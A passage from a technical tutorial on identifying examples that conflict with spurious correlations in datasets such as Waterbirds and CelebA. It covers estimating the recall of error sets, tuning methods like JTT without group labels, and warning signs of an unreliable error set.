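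Finding nothing still sets a limit. If a fraction $p$ of the unflagged examples are conflicting, the probability that $n$ random checks find none is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ empty checks we can say with 95% confidence that the fraction is below roughly $3/n$. For 1,000 checks the limit is 0.3%, which allows up to 297 missed examples. Recall could then be as low as

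$$\frac{90}{90+297} \approx 23\%.$$

So after 1,000 labels, recall could still be anywhere between 23% and 100%. If the search happened to find one missed example, the estimate would be 99 missed examples and 48% recall, although the true recall is 90%.

Showing that recall is at least 80% would take about 13,200 checks that turn up no missed examples. This would probably fail, because a sample of that size has about a three in four chance of containing at least one of the ten missed examples.

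The $3/n$ rule also applies inside the error set. If none of 100 flagged examples is conflicting, up to 3% of the set could still be conflicting. If you label the whole set and find none, the correlation may be complete, or the method may have missed every exception.

### Looking where missed examples are likely

Stratified sampling divides the unflagged examples into parts and samples some parts more heavily. With $N_h$ examples in part $h$, of which someone labels $n_h$ and finds $m_h$ conflicting, the estimated number of missed examples is

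$$\sum_h N_h\,\frac{m_h}{n_h}.$$

Suppose a rough background detector marks 2,000 of the unflagged images as a poor match for their label, and these include eight of the ten missed examples. Labelling 500 of the marked images and 500 of the rest finds two missed examples on average instead of 0.1. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 31 examples to 20, which is still twice the number of missed examples.

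Spending 800 labels on the marked images and 200 elsewhere finds more missed examples, about three on average, but raises the standard error back to 31. Each example found among the other 96,911 images would count as 485, so a single chance find would dominate the estimate.

The guarantee also gets weaker. If checking 500 of the remaining images turns up no missed examples, there could still be up to about 580 among them. If 1,000 random checks of the whole unflagged set turn up none, the limit is 297 for the whole set. Stratified sampling therefore works well for finding missed examples to add to the error set, but it is a poor way to prove that few remain.

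The detector should use different evidence from the method under test. If the identification model has memorised an image of a gull in a forest, its loss on that image is low, so sampling the unflagged images with the highest loss would miss that image again.

### Planting known counterexamples

One way to estimate recall with fewer labels is to add known conflicting examples to the training data before training the identification model, then count how many of them it flags. If it flags 45 of 50, the estimated recall is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 79% to 96%. Getting a similarly narrow interval from random checks would take tens of thousands of labels.

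The interval covers only sampling error. The larger problem is that planted examples may be easier to detect than natural ones. People tend to plant clear cases, such as a large gull in dense forest, while natural exceptions include small birds on muddy shores.

Generated examples can be a worse check. One method that Delzer and Bender tested edits an image until the classifier's prediction changes, then has a person or a trusted model check whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image is a new counterexample. These images are useful for retraining, but the classifier misclassifies all of them, so a similar identification model would flag most of them almost by construction.

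Planting also changes what the test measures. Adding 50 examples to 100 natural ones raises the conflict share by half, which may lower recall. The two errors act in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. It is better to plant a few examples at a time over several runs and compare their scores with those of natural conflicting examples from the hand-labelled sample. If the planted examples score much higher, the recall estimate is probably too high.

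### Group labels hidden in the tuning

An error set can also depend on group labels through the choice of hyperparameters. JTT trains without group labels, but someone has to choose the number of epochs T, the repetition factor λ and the learning rate. Liu and colleagues compared choosing these by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, which requires group labels, with choosing them by average accuracy, which doesn't. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

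| Method | Waterbirds: tuned for worst group | Waterbirds: tuned for average | CelebA: tuned for worst group | CelebA: tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three do worse than an ordinary model tuned for worst-group accuracy (72.6% and 47.2%). Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to more epochs and a weaker penalty on large weights, both of which help a network memorise exceptions.

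Published comparisons often use group labels to choose models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. That makes the comparison fair between methods, but it doesn't predict the accuracy a user without group labels would get. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) more explicitly lists JTT as "validation-group-supervised".

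The number of group labels can be small. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with random parts of the validation set.

| Validation data used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption lists the drop at one twentieth under CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. One twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training data, only about seven of these are waterbirds on land, and each one changes the group's measured accuracy by 14 points. The same fraction of the CelebA validation set is 993 photographs.

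### When the validation data are as one-sided as the training data

Unlike the balanced Waterbirds validation set, real validation data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcut.

Suppose 95% of the validation images were aligned. A model that used only the background would score 95%, and tuning for average accuracy would select it over a model that recognised 94% of birds on any background. On a balanced set, the scores would be 50% and 94%. Balancing the validation data therefore provides group information even if nobody uses the group labels afterwards, because whoever balances the data must know the shortcut.

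Group labels alone don't solve the problem, because a one-sided set has few minority examples. Measuring a group's accuracy to within about 10 points takes roughly 100 examples. For a group that makes up 1.2% of the data, like waterbirds on land, finding that many means labelling more than 8,000 random images.

Delzer and Bender tested this situation in 2026. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had eight training and two validation images. On the tissue images, one uncorrected network scored 99.0% on the validation data and 55.3% on a balanced test set, with a worst-group accuracy of 9.2%.

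On the smiling faces, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with the inaccurate automatic ones. Worse labels shouldn't help, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to having two validation images per minority group, which they say made model selection "inherently unreliable". With two images, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. JTT's tuning needs the same kind of validation data.

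Conflicting examples confirmed by hand can be moved from the training data to the validation set before training the final model. If they all come from the error set, they may be harder than the group as a whole, because the identification model got them all wrong. Including some from the stratified search would reduce this bias.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Several methods choose settings using a substitute for the true groups. The table compares worst-group test accuracy with and without group labels in the validation data.

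| Method | Substitute for worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: with labels, without | CelebA: with labels, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaznavi and colleagues | Worst accuracy over inferred groups | 89.4%, 88.4% | 84.6%, 85.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Average accuracy over caption words | 88.1%, 87.3% | 87.4%, 81.2% |
| JTT | Average accuracy | 86.7%, 62.5% | 81.1%, 40.6% |

Ghaznavi and colleagues infer the groups with an existing method, which splits the validation data into two parts so that the relationship between the trained network's outputs and the labels differs as much as possible between them. They then split each part by class and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst-performing group. The CelebA result is stronger evidence than the Waterbirds result because the Waterbirds validation set is already balanced and their method also retrains the network's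 last layer on half of it.

The inferred groups are useful only if they differ in their share of minority examples. On datasets with strong shortcuts, the average difference was 28.7 percentage points. It was only 0.8 points in the minority class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two MultiNLI classes, so Ghaznavi and colleagues don't apply the method there. Without group labels, a user can't measure this difference directly, but could estimate it by hand-labelling the shortcut in a sample from each inferred group.

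True group labels can also be misleading when they cover only one of several shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two shortcuts and provided labels for one. Their method did better on the worst of the groups defined by both shortcuts when they chose its settings using the inferred groups rather than the incomplete labels.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses a biased model's predictions as the substitute. It sorts validation examples by true label and predicted label, then averages accuracy over the resulting cells:

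$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,\hat y} \text{accuracy on examples with label } y \text{ and biased prediction } \hat y,$$

where K is the number of classes. The cells where the two labels differ are an error set for the validation data, so this score has the same weaknesses. If most examples in the cell for "labelled waterbird, predicted landbird" are really mislabelled landbirds, it rewards a model for reproducing the mistakes. Hand-labelling a sample from each of these cells is as important as checking the error set used for training.

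A simpler choice is worst-class accuracy, which *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses when there are no group labels. It needs no extra model, but it can stay high when accuracy on a small group is low. For example, men are about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data. With accuracies of 47.2% for blond men and 89.1% for blond women, accuracy for the whole blond class would be about 87%, and raising the men's accuracy by 20 points would add only about one point.

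*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require choosing a stopping epoch. It uses a helper model's entire training history to find the examples that need more weight, then builds a balanced training set. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy without group labels or model selection. A user still has to decide how to train the helper model, and those decisions affect which examples are hard for it.

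*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also tests a version of POTER that uses the whole validation set as its reference and is tuned on average validation accuracy. The results suggest that this can work when the validation data resemble the test data, which is not the case if the validation data contain the shortcut and the test data don't.

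The image-editing method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, which had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine cases, also avoids group labels. It chooses settings by how often a teacher's classification confirms that an edit has really changed the class. Instead of group labels, the method therefore needs a teacher that can reliably recognise the true class. In these experiments, the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

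### Signs that an error set is unreliable

The percentages for Waterbirds below come from the reconstruction of JTT's error set.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all flags are in one class | The set is little more than a list of that class | Retrain with balanced classes and no error set, and see whether the error set adds anything |
| Flagged and unflagged examples of a class contradict the shortcut equally often | The errors have little to do with the shortcut | Label a sample of each. On Waterbirds, 26% of flagged waterbirds are on land, against under 1% of unflagged ones |
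| Many flagged labels look wrong | Mislabelled examples outnumber conflicting ones | Have someone label a sample without seeing the recorded labels |
| The set is very large | Training stopped too early, or the task is hard | Train for longer and see which classes leave the set |
| The set is nearly empty | The network has memorised the exceptions | Plot the number of errors after each epoch, and compare with errors on held-out data |
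| Another random start gives a very different set | Many errors are specific to one network | Compare the overlap with chance. Two random sets of 1,089 from 100,000 examples share about 12 |
| Planted counterexamples are missing from the set | Recall is low | Plant subtler and more obvious examples, and see which ones the method misses |
| Validation accuracy is high, but nobody has counted the minority examples | The validation data may contain the same shortcut | Label the shortcut in a random sample of the validation data |
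| The best settings depend on a handful of validation examples | The choice of settings is mostly chance | Resample the validation set with replacement many times, and see how often the same settings win |
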